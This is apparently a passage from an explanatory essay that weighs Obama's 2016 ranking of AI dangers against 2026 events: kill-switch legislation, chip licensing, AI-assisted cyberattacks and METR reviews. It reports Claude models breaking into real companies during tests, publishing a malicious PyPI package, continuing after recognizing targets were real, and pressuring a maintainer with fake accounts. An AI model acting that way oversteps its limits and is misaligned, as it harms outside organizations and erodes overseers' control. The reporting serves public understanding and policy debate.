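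Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies cooperated with the study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make it highly robust against security measures. METR expected agents to be able to make one substantially more robust within months. Its findings may be somewhat gentle, because the companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of their private information, and METR acknowledged that it needed to stay on good terms with them.

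In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", a change highlighted in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two months later METR assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it made no redactions.

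This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but less so about more capable ones. In November, METR reviewed another section of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

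### Who may order a shutdown

A company can stop its own model whenever it likes. The US government's powers are less clear. The June directive shows that the government can get a closed model taken offline, and some people argue that this makes a new law unnecessary. Lieu argues that a new law is needed, because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

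Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. News reports often link the two events. The printed text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the sponsors must have had a draft before the disclosure.

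The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer these systems through a hosted or similar service and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security, which would write the detailed rules, would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. Considering these steps would at least begin to address the disruption a shutdown could cause.

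The department could order a company to act once it had determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
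- a system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Three of the four require no injury or financial loss, so the government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which wouldn't suspend the order, and later go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

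The bill might not have helped in July. It covers systems that companies make available to others, and the research model was for internal use. Its definition of an incident also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test when they broke out of it. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but an emergency is a bad time to have that argument. Open-weight models are another gap. The department must consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions each year, but no definition gives developers control over copies that other people have already downloaded. Lieu has emphasized closed models, which he said were already hacking other companies in an August CNBC interview posted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

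Bill Gates dismissed the whole discussion as nontechnical. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". He would prefer mandatory monitoring. The Hugging Face agents did gain control of other companies' computers without anyone telling them to, but OpenAI could still shut them down, so Gates is right about the shutdown part. The incident also supports his preference for monitoring, since OpenAI had a working switch but no timely reason to use it. But monitoring doesn't settle who can order a shutdown if a company sees a warning and decides to carry on.

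Two other bills cover parts of the same problem. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access, which would help people identify which system to stop. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act requiring developers to build in a way to shut their systems down. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, although the headline of the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) suggests a vote. Rand Paul refused, warning that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's report on the blocked request (2026). His objection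 is stronger against detailed rules about how to build a model than against a requirement that its owner be able to turn it off.

Congress had not passed the AI Kill Switch Act by late November. Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Giella notes that Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they did. He may treat a bill with a Republican sponsor differently. His September remark about "a little gear" barely indicates what he would sign.

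The European Union has comparable powers under its AI Act of 2024. Makers of high-risk systems must include a stop button or something similar so that a human overseer can interrupt the system, and the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These rules mainly cover products on the European market and don't give the EU a way to stop a model running in Virginia.

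### Chips that need a license

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2024 building an off switch into the hardware. As Scribner describes the plan, advanced AI chips would need a valid operating license to run. This reverses Obama's joke, because the chip stops unless somebody keeps authorizing it. The authorities could even stop a stolen copy of a closed model, or an open-weight model in a stranger's data center, if it ran on licensed chips and they knew which licenses to withdraw.

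Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. An AI dangerous enough at hacking to need stopping might also be able to attack the licensing system. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. Governments that distrust the United States have little reason to buy chips it can turn off, and existing chips without the mechanism would keep working for years. Whoever issued the licenses would gain a great deal of power over everyone else's computing, and a fault or a successful attack could stop many harmless systems at once.

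## How Obama's ranking of the dangers has held up

Obama considered hostile people a much greater danger than machines acting on their own. Measured by damage, that ranking still holds at the end of 2026. His guess about when machines might become a worry in their own right has been less accurate, and some of the year's break-ins fit neither category.

### The case for putting hackers first

Someone who shares Obama's ranking might argue that some governments and criminal gangs already want to break into computers, so AI only has to make them better at it, while a machine that attacked people without being told to would need both the ability and a reason. On this view, hackers also don't have to wait for general AI, because a program that is good at finding weak passwords can do harm without being good at anything else. A supporter could also argue that most defenses work against any intruder,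 so a government that guards against hackers first loses little if the ranking is wrong.

That last point is close to the White House's argument in 2016. It is persuasive for a bank or a power company, which wants to keep out any intruder, human or AI, but weaker for an AI company, whose models are already inside its systems.

Two attacks soon bore out the worry about hostile states, and neither needed AI. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked up hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. A month later NotPetya, which also spread by itself, cost companies around the world billions of dollars. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

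### People who attack with AI

By 2025 some hackers were having AI carry out their attacks. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for vulnerable targets, collected passwords, got into networks and chose which files to take. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

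Three months later Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions. The operators had split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers still had to check its results. Anthropic named no victims, which makes the damage hard to judge, but a state using AI to break into other people's systems is almost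 exactly what Obama told his national security team to worry about.

AI played the smallest part in the most expensive case. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported on in November, the hackers spent months on preparation that included sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in the Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI, and that the attack was new because the victim, rather than the attacker, had the AI. Hostile actors certainly caused the $6.3 billion loss, but if Segal is right, it would be a mistake to count it as damage done by AI.

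A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 could greatly help such actors. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

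Nobody is known to have used these weaknesses in an attack, and it is good news that the companies found them before a hostile state revealed them in one. But a state with a comparable model now knows that there is something to find. The discovery also makes it harder to accept Obama's remark that defending against AI is "not conceptually different" from ordinary cybersecurity. A company can patch a badly written program, but when the underlying mathematics is weak, everyone who relies on it has to move to something else. Cryptographers have retired broken algorithms before, so the task is familiar, but it usually takes years.

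Obama's most alarming example remains hypothetical. There is no public record of anyone using AI to obtain nuclear codes or launch a missile.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In August the company discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

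All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

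Claude Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. In the exercise, it found setup instructions telling a company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a scanner at a security company that checks new packages for malware, and Claude used passwords stolen from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.

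Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it recognized that the company was real and continued anyway, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognized that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. These attacks didn't take much sophistication. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) lists weak passwords among the flaws the models exploited.

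In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, since the models had acted on false information. It revised that view in September, after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026. When the researchers strengthened the hints that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from real systems.

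Anthropic concluded that the models had two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task. It also admitted that it should have been slower to accept a model's account of its own beliefs. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring now, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

A separate British test makes it harder to blame everything on the false instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorized actions online. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate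 of attacks.

The Anthropic incidents fit neither of Obama's categories. An AI broke into real companies' systems, which was his first worry, but nobody hostile was directing it. The people in charge wanted it to break into a fictional company. The AI wasn't trying to take over anything, either. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. The closest match in the 2016 conversation is the program whose only job is to get the nuclear codes, except that here the owner meant no harm.

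Accident may be the best word for the incidents, provided it isn't taken to excuse the models, which had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. People told the models to hack and had left the safeguards off, which is a reason to call the incidents misuse, but misuse normally involves somebody who wants the harm or at least doesn't mind it. Loss of control doesn't fit well either. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic could presumably have ended any of them if it had known what was going on.

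The distinction matters because governments answer hostile hackers with sanctions, indictments and retaliation, none of which would have prevented these break-ins. According to Anthropic, properly disconnecting the test machines would have prevented them. Obama's public health model, from the passage that Schneier reprinted, also holds up better here than his ranking does. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package without identifying who or what had written it, but it had already reached 15 systems.

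The known damage was tiny compared with the Binance theft, so the incidents don't overturn Obama's ranking, but they do show that he tied the second danger too closely to general AI. He expected machines to become a problem in their own right once they were as capable as people, yet these models caused trouble while experts still disagreed about whether that point had come. Newer models do better but still aren't safe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replica really was a simulation. Most of the evidence also comes from the company whose models misbehaved, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

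### The forecast

In 2016 Obama said that general AI was a "reasonably long way away", as Crosbie quoted him. He guessed it would take three to five decades, if it came at all, and his advisers thought it very unlikely to arrive before late 2036. That date is still ten years away, but AI has advanced a great deal since 2016.

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled human. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

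The Go match that impressed people in 2016 can be compared with a later result in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until the model got ahead of him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

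Whether this amounts to general AI depends on the definition. If general AI has to match people across the full range of mental tasks, there are clear gaps. A model that completes a task only half the time isn't dependable, and one model took a calendar showing the correct year as a sign that the world was fake. But many of the researchers the White House consulted in 2016 would have watched for skills that transfer between tasks. Claude models now write software, prove theorems and break into computers, which would have looked like a very strong sign at the time.

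Obama's vaguest statement can still be defended, because ten years may count as a reasonably long way. The estimate of three to five decades looks much too long, except under a demanding definition of general AI. Ito told Obama that a few people saw a fairly high chance of it within ten years, and they look closer to the truth than either man. The error matters because Obama was relying on the extra time.

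### What Obama has said since

Obama returned to the subject at length in November 2023, on a podcast from the technology site The Verge. The Verge's *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet* says the interview was recorded hours after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Obama praised the order as the beginning of a framework and said that the more he looked into AI, the more disruptive he expected it to be. He also wanted AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and tests, with some independent verification. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* quotes him as saying this was to make sure "we don't have rogue programs going off and hacking into our financial system".

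The financial system was also his first example in 2016, but he was talking then about the person or organization that would get such a program first. In 2023 his wording had the programs acting by themselves. He may have meant accidents, or he may have been speaking loosely about hackers' tools. This passing example is too little to show that he had reordered the dangers. In the same interview he hoped that governments would teach the public to see AI as "a tool, not a buddy".

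Most of Obama's remarks on AI in 2025 were about work. At Hamilton College in New York on 3 April, he said that advanced models could already code better than perhaps 60 or 70 percent of coders, and that AI would disrupt white-collar professions as much as automation had disrupted factories. He also expected AI to have more impact than smartphones and to arrive faster, according to Rev's transcript, *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College*. But he didn't expect machines to be able to tell a story as well as people, show compassion or inspire a child. In Hartford on 17 June, he said that the AI revolution was "not overhyped" and again predicted shifts in white-collar work, according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

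Obama called for public oversight of AI in two conversations with members of his foundation's leadership programs. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* is undated, but one of the members belonged to the 2025–26 class. Obama noted that government had helped to start earlier technological revolutions, including the internet, whereas private companies control AI. He wanted a "public regulatory structure" to steer it, in part to prevent misinformation and deepfakes and to keep the benefits from going only to a few wealthy corporations, but he hadn't yet seen an effective one. He suggested that people working on AI should rally the public around a short list of issues, and named job displacement, watermarks that identify fabricated content, and safeguards for AI agents. Those safeguards could apply to hackers' agents or to agents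 that go wrong by themselves.

On 10 September 2026, Obama spoke at a private Democratic fundraiser in Manhattan with Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026), citing The New York Times, quotes him as saying that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He urged Jeffries to start a very public conversation about AI policy if Democrats won the House, and wanted the party's 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) adds that he would campaign on safety, protecting children and what to do about lost jobs. He said he was not a "doomer", according to Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026).

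It isn't clear from the published excerpts whether Obama was thinking mainly of hackers, of machines acting on their own or of something else. He sounds more urgent than in 2016 and is more troubled by the speed of development and the companies' control over it. But those concerns would make sense whichever danger he ranked first.

Obama doesn't seem to have returned to the power-cord joke in public. Neither the Hamilton transcript nor the reports of his September remarks mention switching AI off. His support for regulation doesn't mean that he has changed his mind, since a person can want strict rules for AI companies and still think a dangerous machine could be unplugged.
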